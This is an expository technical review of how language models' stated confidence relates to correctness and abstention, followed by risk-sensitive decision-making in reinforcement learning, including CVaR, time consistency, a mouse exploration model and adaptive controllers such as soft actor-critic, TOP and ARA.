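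Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained one probe to predict how often a model answered each question correctly over 50 attempts and another to predict the confidence it stated. In one 7-billion-parameter model, the first probe explained 55% of the variation on new questions and the second explained 85%. The cosine similarity between the probes' directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model encodes how likely it is to be right but fails to use this information when it states its confidence.

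The geometry alone does not establish that conclusion. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular too, and the outputs of perpendicular probes can still rise and fall together if the underlying activity is correlated. Comparing prompts gives stronger evidence. The directions for confidence and accuracy had a similarity of up to +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but as low as −0.63 when it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same response. This suggests asking for the rating in a separate call.

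*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) also reports that probes detected when a model was working from corrupted input, while the model's stated confidence mostly reflected whether the final output looked plausible. But a successful probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it. Probing also requires access to the model's internals and a set of labelled questions.

### Correctness or commitment

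If verbal confidence isn't just token probability, it could be a better estimate of correctness or an estimate of something else. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested these possibilities in two stages. Each model first answered a question and then, in a separate call, rated its confidence with one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Non-reasoning models also gave a rating from 0 to 100. Later, the model saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or abstain, a choice the earlier prompts had not mentioned.

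Kumaran then calculated two AUROCs for each confidence measure, one for predicting whether the answer was correct and one for predicting whether the model would stand by it. The results for four non-reasoning models on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, were:

| Model | Verbal (labels): correctness | Verbal (labels): decision | Token probability: correctness | Token probability: decision |
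|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

These models also answered harder questions from MMLU-Pro. Across the eight combinations of model and test, the median gap between the two AUROCs was +0.13 for labels, +0.20 for numeric ratings (excluding one case where almost every rating was 100), and +0.02 for temperature-scaled token probabilities. The gap for token probabilities was not reliably above zero, though Gemma 3 and GPT-4o had clear gaps of +0.14 and +0.10 on SimpleQA. The pattern for verbal confidence held when Kumaran removed the warning "better to be safe than sorry" from the abstention prompt, even though GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%.

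Token probabilities predicted correctness better than verbal ratings in all eight cases, as measured by AUROC. They also had much lower calibration error, with an ECE of 0.02 to 0.07 compared with 0.09 to 0.41, but AUROC is the fairer comparison because Kumaran fitted a temperature to the token probabilities and left the verbal ratings uncorrected.

Four reasoning models answered questions from four tests, including the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam. The gap for verbal confidence was positive in 15 of 16 cases, with a median of +0.16. Token probabilities again showed no reliable gap, but they were a much weaker measure here, available in only seven cases and worse than verbal confidence at predicting correctness in four of them. For two of the tests, the probabilities after the full reasoning were close to certainty, so Kumaran had to interrupt the reasoning 95% of the way through and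 ask for a current answer.

#### The rival account

A gap like this can appear even if a model's verbal confidence is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half its questions and 60% of the time on the other half, and reports those figures as its confidence. It stands by its answer whenever its confidence is above 75%. Its confidence then predicts its decisions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. The AUROC for predicting correctness is only 0.70, a gap of +0.30, because some answers given with 90% confidence are wrong and many given with 60% confidence are right.

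To rule out this explanation, Kumaran fitted a straight line that predicts verbal confidence from token probability, then kept the residual, the difference between the actual rating and the prediction. Kumaran argues that if verbal confidence is only a noisy reading of the evidence for the answer, the residual should be noise and predict nothing. But for label ratings in non-reasoning models, the residual still predicted the later decision in all eight cases (median AUROC 0.64), though not correctness (median 0.49). When Kumaran reversed the procedure, the residual of token probability predicted both correctness (0.69) and the decision (0.63).

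In some cases the residual's AUROC for correctness was below 0.5. The calculation itself can produce such values, which makes them less convincing as evidence against the rival account, though Kumaran treats them as especially strong evidence. When nearly all ratings are the same, subtracting a multiple of token probability leaves a residual that falls as token probability rises. In the case where 98.6% of numeric ratings were 100, the residual's AUROC for correctness was 0.22, although the ratings themselves contained almost no information. The same effect lowers the AUROC for the decision, so the reported values, if anything, understate how well the residual predicts decisions.

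A bigger difficulty is that noise can affect both the rating and the decision. If a model recalls the wrong winner of a prize, that error may raise its stated confidence and also lead it to keep the answer. The residual would then predict the decision but not correctness, as Kumaran found, even if the rating was an estimate of correctness. The analysis therefore shows that verbal confidence contains something that influences or accompanies the decision but does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. It can't show whether this is a readiness to commit or a mistaken belief. Kumaran doesn't claim that verbal confidence is uninformative about correctness or that it isn't confidence.

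#### Evidence from inside the model

Kumaran also trained probes on Gemma 4's activity just after it answered, before it saw the abstention prompt. One probe predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, while another predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. The two probes' directions were almost perpendicular (cosine similarity −0.01). Gemma 3 gave similar results. The abstention probe reached only 0.68 before the model had answered, so most of the signal appears once there is an answer to assess.

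Gemma 4 abstained on 14% of its correct answers and 17% of its wrong ones, so its decisions to abstain were only weakly related to correctness. This makes the perpendicular directions less surprising. The weak correctness probe is more informative because it did about as well as the three confidence measures combined, which gives little sign that the model has much unused knowledge of the kind Miao and Ungar describe. The two results may still be compatible, since Miao and Ungar predicted average success over many attempts and Kumaran predicted whether a single answer was right.

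An earlier steering experiment by Kumaran, Daw and colleagues changed how often a model abstained. In a later experiment, Kumaran took the direction associated with high verbal confidence in Gemma 4 and removed the part it shared with token probability. On 200 test questions, pushing the model's activity towards low confidence along the remaining direction made it abstain more often. Pushing towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained anyway. Pushing along the equivalent direction for token probability also changed abstention, so both signals seem to affect the choice. Kumaran did not repeat this test in Gemma 3, where the two original directions were too similar to separate.

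A model's stated confidence is not always closely related to whether it commits to an answer. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) found only a weak link between stated confidence and abstention in ten versions of open models. Their stated confidence was nearly always close to the maximum, which left little variation to compare with their decisions. The result also depended on how the researchers classified abstentions.

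### The hard-easy effect

Michael and colleagues found that language models are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern also seen in people, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. The table illustrates this with two OpenAI models' accuracy and average stated confidence on logic puzzles from the US law school admission test (LSAT), yes-or-no trivia (BoolQ), reading questions from the SAT, and science questions (SciQ).

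| Test | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o confidence | o3 accuracy | o3 confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT logic | 36% | 86% | 97% | 82% |
| BoolQ | 85% | 93% | 86% | 83% |
| SAT reading | 93% | 79% | 98% | 76% |
| SciQ | 97% | 92% | 98% | 83% |

On the same puzzles, GPT-4o was overconfident by 50 percentage points and o3, a reasoning model, was underconfident by 15. Whether a model is overconfident or underconfident therefore depends on how hard the test is for that model. GPT-4o's accuracy varied by 61 points between tests, while its confidence varied by only 14.

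Confidence that changes too little with difficulty is enough to cause both overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones. In the age-at-death task, widening the margin for a correct guess from one year to twenty raised the chance of being correct by 82 percentage points but average confidence by only 46. On a straight line through the results for those two margins, confidence matches accuracy at about 66%, exceeds it below that point, and falls short of it above.

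A model's confidence can vary less than its success rate across easy and hard tasks and still be the best available estimate. Suppose half of a model's tasks are easy, with a 90% success rate, and half are hard, with a 30% success rate. The model has only a cue that identifies the difficulty correctly 75% of the time. When the cue indicates an easy task, the model succeeds 75% of the time, and when it indicates a hard one, 45% of the time. If the model reports those two figures as its confidence, it is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence averages 68% on the easy tasks and 53% on the hard ones, so an evaluator who sorts the tasks by true difficulty will find underconfidence on the easy tasks and overconfidence on the hard ones.

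This can't fully account for the models' overconfidence in the age-at-death task, because the prompt stated the margin, and a one-year margin is clearly harder to meet than a twenty-year one. Michael and colleagues measured how much overconfidence rose with difficulty, using a coefficient that is 0 when overconfidence stays constant and near 1 when confidence hardly responds to difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996. Chat models averaged 0.73 and reasoning models 0.17.

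Some reasoning models may have done well by recalling the official life tables used to score the task. An automated judge found strong evidence of such recall in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of those from o3. Two Claude reasoning models showed almost none and still scored 0.18 and 0.33, so recall probably does not explain all of the reasoning models' advantage.

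Models also have trouble judging difficulty when nobody states it. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested models on a graduate economics exam. The models could identify the hardest tasks, but among the rest, their difficulty ratings barely tracked their success. Irrelevant information hurt their performance most on problems they had rated as easy.

### Choosing a readout for decisions

A system that hands low-confidence answers to a person needs a confidence score that separates right answers from wrong ones. For a non-reasoning model on multiple-choice questions, Kumaran's results support using token probabilities with a fitted temperature. The designer should fit the temperature and read the probabilities under the same prompt, because Kim and Kang's scores changed considerably when the instruction changed. For a reasoning model, verbal confidence may predict correctness as well as token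 probabilities or better. Repeated sampling is another option if the extra computation is acceptable.

Verbal confidence is a weak safeguard against a model's mistakes if the same signal drives both its rating and its willingness to answer. A filter that accepts only highly rated answers will then mostly accept those the model would have chosen to give anyway, including its confident errors. Verbal confidence is more useful for predicting when the model will abstain. A rating of one answer also doesn't directly give the chance of completing a task with many steps, where errors can accumulate.

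The success rate behind a given confidence number depends on the mix of tasks, whichever readout the designer chooses. In the example with the unreliable cue, acting on a report of 75% breaks even under the earlier payoffs of 1 point for success and −3 for failure. If hard tasks become 80% of the total and the model keeps reporting the same figures, those 75% reports will be right only 56% of the time, and the system will lose about 0.77 points on average each time it acts on one.

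## From a confidence estimate to a cautious or bold choice

The 75% threshold in the earlier examples, where success earned 1 point and failure lost 3, comes from a general rule. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, derive it in order to test whether language models follow it. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points, and abstaining scores 0. An agent with confidence c expects c − (1 − c)λ points from answering, so it should answer when that figure is at least 0, which means when

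c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

The threshold is 50% for λ = 1, 90% for λ = 9 and 99% for λ = 99. An agent that answers below the threshold or abstains above it loses, on average, (1 + λ) times the distance between its confidence and the threshold. For example, an agent that answers with 80% confidence when λ = 9 loses 10 × 0.1 = 1 point on average. Wang and colleagues call this loss "regret" and calculate it from the agent's stated confidence, not its true success rate.

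Large penalties require very accurate confidence near the top of the scale. If λ = 99 and an agent is right only 95% of the time when it reports 99% confidence, it loses an average of 4 points on each of those answers. An agent that reports confidence in steps of 5%, as chat models mostly do, can pass the 99% threshold only by reporting 100%.

Abstaining may also gain or lose points. If handing a question to a person scores h points, the threshold for answering becomes (λ + h)/(1 + λ). With λ = 9, the threshold is 95% when h = 0.5 and 85% when h = −0.5.

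### Adding a preference about risk

The threshold maximises average points, so it suits a risk-neutral agent. CVaR adds a preference about risk. In terms of the return's quantiles q(τ), it is

CVaR = (1/α) ∫₀^α q(τ) dτ

Suppose an agent can take a sure 4 points or a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2. When α is at least 0.2, the worst fraction α of outcomes contains all the losses and some of the wins, so the gamble's CVaR is

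[0.2 × (−10) + (α − 0.2) × 10] / α = 10 − 4/α

This is 6 at α = 1, 2 at α = 0.5, and −10 at α = 0.2 or below. The agent gambles only when 10 − 4/α exceeds 4, which requires α above 2/3.

CVaR can also be read as a way to allow for errors in the agent's probabilities. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) proved that CVaR equals the average outcome under the worst possible errors in the agent's model, when those errors can multiply the probability of any sequence of events by at most 1/α. At α = 2/3, the chance of losing the gamble can rise from 0.2 to 0.3, which lowers the average to 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, the same as the sure option.

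This is why caution can offset overconfidence. If the true chance of winning is 0.5, the gamble is worth 0 points on average. A risk-neutral agent that believes the chance is 0.8 expects 6 points, so it gambles and earns 4 points less on average than it would from the sure option. An agent with the same belief and α = 0.5 values the gamble at 2 points and declines it.

The correction is crude, though. The cautious agent still overvalues the gamble by 2 points, so it would wrongly prefer the gamble to a guaranteed 1 point. If its belief of 0.8 were accurate, its caution would make it earn 2 points less on average.

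Adjusting an agent's caution also cannot help it tell good gambles from bad ones. Suppose half of these gambles have a 90% chance of winning and half have a 10% chance, but the agent estimates 80% for all of them. With α = 0.5, it declines every gamble and earns 4 points each time. An agent with the same α that could tell them apart would accept the good ones, which have a CVaR of 6 and an average of 8, and decline the rest, earning 6 points on average. No setting of α would let the first agent choose this way, because it gives every gamble the same estimate.

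### Exponential utility and exploration bonuses

Exponential utility is an older way to build in risk aversion. In *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023), Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz give the value of a random return Z as

−(1/k) ln E[exp(−kZ)] ≈ mean − (k/2) × variance

where E means the average and a larger k means more caution. The approximation holds for small k. The gamble above has a mean of 6 and a variance of 64, and the exact formula makes it worth less than the sure 4 once k exceeds about 0.052.

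Unlike CVaR, exponential utility takes every outcome into account. At k = 0.1, the gamble is worth 1.8 points. Increasing the prize from 10 to 1,000 raises its value to 6.1, so the agent accepts. At α = 0.2, the gamble's CVaR stays at −10 however large the prize, because the worst fifth of outcomes is all losses.

The effect of k also depends on the units of reward. An agent with k = 0.05 accepts the original gamble but declines it if every amount is ten times larger. An agent that uses CVaR makes the same choice in both cases.

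An exploration bonus increases the value of options the agent knows little about. In the earlier example, five networks' estimates for the untried action C had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. A bonus of one standard deviation raises C's value to 7, above action A, which always gives a reward of 5. The bonus shrinks as the agent learns about C. By contrast, CVaR at α = 0.5 lowers the value of action B, which gives a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability, to 0. This penalty remains even after a thousand tries because the rewards themselves are random.

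An agent can therefore be cautious about known risks and still seek out unfamiliar options.

### Caution as knowledge and reserves change

If α expresses a preference about outcomes, the agent has no reason to change it as it learns more. Its choices will still change as its estimates do. With α = 0.5, it declines the gamble while it believes the chance of winning is 0.8, and accepts once it has good evidence that the chance is 0.9.

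If α instead expresses distrust of the model, it should rise towards 1 as the model improves. Some learning algorithms adjust α during training on roughly this basis. But a Bayesian agent's probability of failure already averages over what it doesn't know, so lowering α in unfamiliar states counts the same uncertainty twice.

Whether reserves should affect caution depends on the utility function. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz use the Arrow–Pratt coefficient, −u″(x)/u′(x), which measures how sharply the utility function u bends at wealth x. For an agent that values x points at √x, the coefficient is 1/(2x), so the agent becomes less cautious as it gets richer. If it starts with 10 points, it prefers a sure gain of 4 to a gamble with an 80% chance of gaining 10 and a 20% chance of losing 10 (√14 = 3.74 against 0.8√20 + 0.2√0 = 3.58), but if it starts with 20, it prefers the gamble (5.01 against 4.90).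 Exponential utility has a constant coefficient, k, so reserves make no difference. Reserves also don't affect choices based on CVaR, because adding a fixed amount to every outcome raises the CVaR of every option equally.

Homeostatic reinforcement learning derives an attitude to risk from the agent's needs. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent with internal variables hᵢ, such as energy or temperature, that each have a set point hᵢ*. The agent's drive is its distance from those set points,

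d = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|^m)^(1/n)

and the reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive.

With one variable, m = 4 and n = 2, the drive is the square of the deficit. An agent that is 10 units short of energy has a drive of 100. Eating 5 units reduces the drive to 25, for a reward of 75. An even chance of 10 units or nothing has an average reward of 50, so the agent prefers the sure 5 units and would accept as little as 2.9 units instead of the gamble. It is also loss-averse, because losing 5 units raises the drive by 125, while gaining 5 lowers it by 75. If the agent is also 10 units short of water, the reward for the same food falls from 75 to 38.

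The agent is risk-averse because Yoshida and colleagues assume that the exponents satisfy m > n > 1. If m = n, the drive for a single variable equals the deficit, and the agent is risk-neutral until it reaches its set point. The theory therefore explains risk aversion only if there is an independent reason for the drive function's curvature. Yoshida and colleagues cite an argument that the curve's properties are compatible with how survival probability varies in nature.

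This agent also becomes bolder as its reserves fall, unlike the one that values points at √x. At a deficit of 20 units, it needs 4.2 sure units to give up the same food gamble, compared with 2.9 before. Neither formula accounts for a threshold below which the animal dies. An animal that will die tonight without 10 units should take an even chance of 10 over a sure 5, because 5 units would not keep it alive.

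### Caution after good or bad luck

When an agent makes several decisions in a row, its designer must choose whether α applies to the total return or to each step. Suppose luck first gives the agent 0 or 10 points with equal probability. It then chooses between the sure 4 and the same gamble, and α is 0.5. There are four possible plans:

| After 0 points | After 10 points | Average total | CVaR of total |
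|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 4 | Sure 4 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Gamble | Sure 4 | 10 | 6.0 |
| Sure 4 | Gamble | 10 | 3.2 |
| Gamble | Gamble | 11 | 4.0 |

The plan with the highest CVaR is to gamble after bad luck and play safe after good luck. Under this plan, the worst half of all totals comes from exactly the runs that begin with bad luck. After bad luck, the agent should therefore maximise its average total, as if α had risen to 1. After good luck, it should avoid any result bad enough to put its total in the worst half, as if α had fallen to 0.

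If the agent recalculates with α = 0.5 after bad luck, however, it values the gamble at 2, so it abandons its plan and takes the sure 4. The CVaR of its total, judged from the start, then drops from 6 to 4. A plan is time-consistent if it remains optimal when the agent solves the problem again later. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) gives a matching condition for risk measures: if two plans give the same reward now and one is no riskier from the next step onwards, it must be no riskier overall. Reapplying α = 0.5 to the remaining return breaks this condition, because the sure 4 looks better at the second step in both cases, but the plan that includes a gamble looks better at the start.

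#### Keeping to the original plan

One solution is for the agent to remember its running total. Bäuerle and Ott developed this method for CVaR in 2011. It uses the fact that

CVaR = max over b of { b − (average shortfall below b) / α }

The agent first fixes a target b, then minimises its average shortfall below b. In the example, the best target is 10. After bad luck, the sure 4 leaves the agent 6 short, while the gamble leaves it 20 short a fifth of the time, or 4 on average, so it gambles. After good luck, the sure 4 leaves no shortfall and the gamble leaves 2 on average, so it takes the sure 4. The average shortfall across both cases is 2, which gives a CVaR of 10 − 2/0.5 = 6, as in the table. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) combines this approach with learned return distributions and a search over a grid of starting values, and proves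 a bound on how far the resulting CVaR can be below the best possible.

Chow and colleagues proposed that the agent track its current risk level instead. After each step, the agent multiplies this level by the factor the worst-case weighting applied to the state it reached. In the example, that factor is 2 after bad luck and 0 after good luck, so a level of 0.5 becomes 1 or 0. This is attractive because the level always stays between 0 and 1, while a running total can take any value.

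But Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) showed in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that this recursion can choose the wrong policy, even though it correctly evaluates a fixed one. The same problem appears in the example if good luck is worth 3 points instead of 10. The best plan is then always to take the sure 4, which has a CVaR of 4, but the recursion gives 5.

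The error arises because the recursion divides the worst-case weight between good and bad luck before it finds the best action for that division. A real agent must choose its actions first, and each plan has some division that brings its CVaR down to 4 or less. In this example, the recursion also rates the gamble and the sure 4 as equally good after bad luck, but an agent that broke the tie by gambling would get a CVaR of 3.6. Hau and colleagues note that the running-total method does not have this flaw.

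Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, found a more basic limit on tracking the risk level. They constructed a problem in which no single policy of this kind is optimal for every starting α. They advise designers to train a policy for the particular risk level they want, since a trained agent may not behave optimally if an operator later changes that level.

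#### Applying the same risk level at every step

A designer can also keep α constant and still get a time-consistent agent by nesting the calculation. The agent finds the CVaR of the last step's reward, adds it to the reward of the step before, takes the CVaR of that sum, and so on back to the start. In the example, it plans to take the sure 4 in both cases and does so.

The drawback of nested CVaR is that its caution compounds over successive steps. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives the example of a series of steps that each pay 1 point with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. At α = 0.1, a single step has a CVaR of −1. Over four steps, nested CVaR is −4, as if losing every time were certain, when its probability is only 1 in 10,000. The CVaR of the four-step total is +0.88.

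They also showed that nested CVaR can have the same effect as exaggerating a hazard. If an agent has a 5% chance of dying at each step before it reaches a reward, then at α = 0.1 it behaves like a risk-neutral agent facing a 50% chance. Over three steps, its true chance of survival is 86%, but it values the reward as if the chance were 12.5%.

In a gridworld with lava along the bottom row, the nested agent headed straight for the top before crossing. An agent that applied CVaR to the total return took a riskier route at first, then stayed further from the lava once it had survived the early danger. Gagne and Dayan describe this shift as the reverse of the "house money" effect, in which gamblers take more risks after a win.

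Discounting can change an agent's caution regardless of how lucky it has been. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz give an example with exponential utility at k = 1. In each round, the agent chooses between an even chance of 0 or 4 points and a safer option that pays 1 point with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1. Each round counts for a quarter as much as the one before. An agent that applies exponential utility to the discounted total plans to take the safer option in the first round and the riskier one from then on, because the later stakes are smaller. But if it restarts the calculation in the second round, it chooses the safer option again. An agent that applies exponential utility recursively chooses the safer option every time. Without discounting, the two methods agree.

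Time consistency therefore does not settle whether an ideal agent should change its caution after good or bad luck. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) points out that the meaning of time consistency depends on which recursive equations the designer uses. The choice should depend on who bears the losses. If an operator cares only about the total at the end of the day, a gain at one step can make up for a loss at another, so α should apply to the total. If each step affects a different patient, a good result for one does not make up for a bad result for another, which is a reason to apply α at every step.

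### Fear and risk attitude in mice

Shen's *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes* uses nested CVaR to model 26 mice exploring an unfamiliar object in a familiar arena. The object was harmless and offered no reward. Every mouse began with cautious visits, keeping its tail behind its nose as it approached. Twelve "brave" mice became confident and later visited less often, five "intermediate" mice became confident and kept visiting at a steady rate, and nine "timid" mice never became confident.

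The model mouse chooses between a safe nest and the object, and it imagines that a predator may detect it. Three parts of the model control its behaviour:

- **A belief about the hazard.** The chance of detection rises the longer the mouse stays at the object. The mouse starts with a prior for this chance and updates it after every safe visit.
- **A risk level α.** A lower α gives more weight to being caught.
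- **An exploration bonus.** The bonus runs down while the mouse is at the object, faster on confident visits, and builds up again at the nest.

The strength of the prior matters as much as its average. Suppose two mice start by expecting detection on 20% of visits, but the first holds this belief as if it had seen 1 detection in 5 visits and the second as if it had seen 20 in 100. After ten safe visits, the first mouse's estimate falls to 7% but the second's only to 18%. In Shen's fits, brave mice had flexible priors like the first mouse's, while timid mice had inflexible priors in which the hazard rose steeply on longer visits. In the model, a timid mouse uses up its exploration bonus before it loses its fear. It then makes only occasional short visits, so it never gathers enough evidence that longer ones are safe.

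The timid mice also tended to have a lower fitted α, which might suggest that they disliked risk more. However, the data could not separate risk attitude from prior fear. At first, a risk-neutral mouse that expects a 20% hazard acts much like one that expects 10% and has α = 0.5. Shen found that the model fitted the full range of behaviour equally well when α was 1 for every mouse and only the priors varied. It could not do so when only α varied. This favours differences in belief as the explanation, but the comparison is uneven because the hazard prior has six adjustable numbers and α is only one.

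Nine other mice met a familiar object in a new setting. The brave ones had a higher fitted α than the brave mice in the main experiment, which Shen calls surprising if α is a stable trait. The fitted α may partly reflect what the mice believed about the object.

A reviewer of an earlier version, *Risking your Tail*, noted that in theory the effect of a prior fades with experience while risk aversion persists. This difference is hard to detect in the safe arena, because once a mouse has learned that the hazard is close to zero, even a low α barely raises the hazard it acts on. A small but real hazard would make a better test. After enough experience, every mouse should estimate a 5% hazard correctly, but a mouse with α = 0.5 would still act as if it were 10%. Another reviewer argued that the behaviour was simple enough to have many explanations, so the internal states in the model remain a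 hypothesis.

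## Controllers that adjust exploration and risk level during learning

Each of Shen's model mice kept the same risk level across all its visits. Designers of reinforcement learners also often fix α or the exploration rate before training. But an untrained agent may need a different setting from one that has trained for a million steps. Some designs instead let a state-based controller choose the setting. Older controllers regulate exploration, and later ones regulate the risk level.

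### Holding randomness near a target

Soft actor-critic is a learning algorithm for continuous movements, such as those of a robot's joints. Its agent earns a bonus at every step for acting unpredictably. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, define the objective as the average of

Σ [r + T · H(s)]

where r is the reward, H(s) is the entropy of the agent's policy in state s, and T is a temperature that sets how much randomness is worth. (They write the temperature as α, but it has nothing to do with the risk level.)

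The best policy under this objective gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where Q is the action's value and T is the temperature. In a one-step choice between actions worth 5 and 4, an agent with T = 1 picks the better action 73% of the time. If the designer multiplies every reward by ten, the task is the same, but the agent now picks the better action more than 99.99% of the time and hardly explores. It would need T = 10 to behave as before. The right temperature also shifts during training, because rewards grow as the agent improves.

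Haarnoja and colleagues therefore set a target entropy, H*, and let the algorithm find the temperature. After each batch of experience, it applies

T′ = T + c(H* − H)

where H is the policy's average entropy and c is a learning rate. With a target of 1.0, a measured entropy of 0.6 and c = 0.1, T rises by 0.04, and it keeps rising until the policy is random enough. The rule comes from a constrained problem, in which the agent maximises its reward while keeping its average entropy at or above H*. Since only the average counts, the agent can be almost deterministic where one action is clearly best and more random where several are about equally good.

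The automatic version worked well on all the simulated tasks, which removed the need to tune the temperature for each one. A four-legged robot also learned to walk in about two hours of real time. It had practised only on flat ground, but could walk up and down a slope, push through wooden blocks and step down stairs.

Soft actor-critic measures the entropy of its policy, which is the quantity it is meant to control. If the temperature is wrong, the entropy drifts from its target and the next updates push it back. However, entropy does not indicate what the agent has yet to learn. A robot that moves its joints at random has high entropy but may discover very little.

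Language models, whose actions are tokens, can also lose randomness during reinforcement learning. As training reinforces the answers that scored well, their samples tend to become more alike. One common method draws several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the answers are all identical, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that question. A control loop like the one in soft actor-critic could counter this by raising the entropy weight whenever the model's average entropy falls below a target.

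With a large vocabulary, a small change in temperature can have a large effect. Suppose the right next token scores 15 points above each of 100,000 wrong ones. At temperature T = 1, the model picks the right token 97% of the time, but at T = 1.2 it does so only 73% of the time, because the small probabilities of the wrong tokens add up. A target for average randomness across tokens also doesn't specify where the randomness should occur, so a model could meet it by varying its spelling while trying the same solution every time.

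### Choosing between optimism and pessimism

A designer can also let the agent try several settings and keep the ones that work. A bandit algorithm does this by repeatedly picking one option, observing only that option's result, and shifting towards the options that have done best. Agent57, a game-playing agent from 2020, used a bandit to choose among policies ranging from very exploratory to purely exploitative. It was the first agent to beat the human baseline on all 57 games in a standard Atari collection, according to *Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Moskovitz, Parker-Holder and colleagues, 2021).

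Their own method, TOP, uses a bandit to control how the agent estimates values. An agent that favours the highest estimates will often favour actions it has overestimated. One common remedy is to train two value networks and use the lower of their estimates, but this also steers the agent away from actions whose value is uncertain, so it explores less. TOP makes the strength of the correction adjustable:

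estimate = mean + βσ

where σ measures the disagreement between the two networks. If they estimate 4 and 6, the mean is 5 and σ, as Moskovitz and colleagues define it, is 1.41. Setting β to −0.71 gives 4, the lower of the two. TOP chooses between β = −1, which gives 3.6, and β = 0, which gives 5. Moskovitz and colleagues count β = 0 as optimistic because the mean itself tends to be too high.

TOP draws one of the two settings at the start of each episode, with probabilities proportional to exp(w), where w is the setting's weight. At the end of the episode, it updates the weight of the setting it used:

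w′ = w + ηf/p

Here f is the change in total reward since the previous episode, p is the probability that TOP gave to the chosen setting, and η is a step size. Dividing by p makes the updates to rarely used settings larger, which compensates for their being updated less often. If two settings start with equal weights, η is 0.1 and the reward improves by 1, the probability of the chosen setting rises from 50% to 55%.

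Moskovitz and colleagues added TOP to a standard pessimistic algorithm and ran it ten times on each of seven simulated movement tasks. Average reward rose significantly on six. On HalfCheetah, a running task, it rose from 9,566 to 13,144. Part of this gain came from learning the full distribution of returns, which alone raised the reward to 11,170. The bandit alone raised it to 12,477.

Fixed optimism did better than fixed pessimism on HalfCheetah, but worse on Hopper, a one-legged robot. TOP roughly matched the better setting on both tasks, so its main benefit there was removing the need to know the better setting in advance. TOP's preferred setting also changed during training on Ant, a four-legged robot, becoming more pessimistic until about halfway through and then more optimistic.

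The bandit gets feedback only once per episode, and that feedback is noisy because a lucky episode makes the next one look bad whichever setting the agent used. *Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that moderate pessimism helped on the Walker and Ant tasks but that a bandit failed to find it. Quick gains in reward did not seem to correlate with how efficiently the agent learned overall. Like soft actor-critic, the paper's alternative measures the quantity it is trying to control. It estimates the bias in the agent's values after every training step and uses this estimate to adjust the pessimism.

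Pessimism in this sense corrects overestimated values but does not necessarily make an agent careful. TOP's bandit scores each setting only by total reward, so it will favour a setting that causes more falls if the reward is high enough to make up for them.

### Caution from novelty

Automatic Risk Adaptation (ARA), by Schubert and colleagues, controls the risk level itself. At every step it computes the random network distillation error, which is larger for unfamiliar states, and divides it by its running average to get u. It then sets

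α = e^(−u)

so u = 0.2 gives α = 0.82, u = 1 gives 0.37 and u = 2 gives 0.14. In the earlier choice between a sure 4 points and a gamble on winning or losing 10, the agent gambled only if α was above 2/3. Under ARA, this means it gambles only when u is below about 0.4.

Because of the division, u measures novelty relative to the agent's own past. If the running average follows recent errors closely, u will stay near 1 and α near 0.37, however familiar the environment becomes. If the average changes slowly, α will rise as the errors shrink. The second pattern is closer to what Schubert and colleagues observed on a walking task, where α dropped early as the robot reached new states and then slowly rose.

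The argument for adapting α was that, in the windy gridworld, no fixed risk level made up for a change in the wind. But the experiment tested only fixed values, so it doesn't show that ARA would have chosen a better one.

The ARA experiments used simulated robots, with five training runs per method. In one experiment, the friction of the robot's feet and the mass of its torso changed by up to 20% from episode to episode, and the robot could not observe either directly. On a four-legged robot, ARA's final return was at least 14% higher than that of a risk-neutral agent or any of three agents with α fixed at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. On a one-legged robot, ARA did about as well as the best fixed setting, α = 0.75, which was the worst setting on the four-legged robot. ARA therefore did well on both robots without anyone choosing α for each, which is much the same advantage that TOP has.

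The largest effect was on a two-legged robot crossing rough ground, where ARA eventually fell about a quarter as often as the risk-neutral agent and a seventh as often as the agents with fixed α. The fixed settings were cautious and meant to prevent falls, but agents using them fell more often than the risk-neutral agent.

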